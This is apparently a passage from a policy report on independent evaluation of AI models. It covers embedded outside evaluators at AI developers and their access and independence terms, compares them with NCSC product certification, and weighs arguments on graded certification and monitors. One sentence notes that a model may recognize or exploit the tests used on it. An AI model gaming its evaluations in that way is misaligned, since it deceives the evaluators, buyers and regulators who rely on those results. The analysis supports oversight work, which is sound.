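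| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Registration and conduct of auditors |
| White House accord and company pledges | No | The developer | Nothing specific, because the promises are voluntary |

### Evaluators inside the companies

The last row covers promises that the leading developers made in September 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they committed to using independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies and give them access like that of an employee.

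Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

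These terms are better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on that model. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

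The companies also choose their evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, appears not to meet this condition. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly.

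NCSC teams saw a manufacturer's design documents and source code, and the manufacturer neither chose nor paid them. METR's team may see more of how an AI developer works than NCSC teams saw of a manufacturer. But a manufacturer that withdrew from an NCSC evaluation got no rating, while an AI developer that ends a voluntary arrangement can keep selling its models.

### The case for grades and the case against

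The best argument for graded AI certification is that buyers can't examine the evidence themselves. A hospital can't inspect a developer's training records, and the developer has legitimate reasons to keep many of them confidential. Independent auditors could see the records and report how much of the developer's claims they could verify. The hospital could then require a particular assurance level in its contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing, especially for health and defense.

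Patel gives another argument for grades, although he doesn't propose a scale for AI. By the end of an evaluation, he says, the evaluators know which features they tested thoroughly and which only lightly, but the certificate records only the word "certified". A graded verdict could convey more of this. He is unsure whether purchasing departments would consider the extra detail.

Law could also create the demand for evaluation that the NCSC never had. In an essay the California committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI models to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and releases to be blocked if models don't meet high safety standards. Under such a rule, a developer couldn't avoid evaluation by finding less demanding customers.

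The argument against grading AI models is that buyers will assume a higher grade means a safer product, and evaluators can't yet support that ranking. They lack exact requirements to test against, a model may recognize or exploit the tests, and the next release may behave differently. A grade could then do harm by making an official confident enough to give a model access that its evaluators never considered.

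Patel goes further and argues that the failures probably come from certification itself rather than any one standard, because similar complaints have recurred over forty years and under three evaluation systems. The warning is serious, but his study is qualitative. It draws on published records and his own work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how often the failures occur. Some of the NCSC's problems also had specific causes, such as too few evaluators and buyers, which money and legislation might reduce.

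The objections are strongest against a single grade for a whole model. They are weaker against a grade for the depth of an audit, which doesn't claim that the model is safe, or a grade for a monitor with an exact policy and stable code. A hospital that bought an agent with a highly rated monitor would still know only that the agent couldn't take certain forbidden actions, not whether its medical advice was good.
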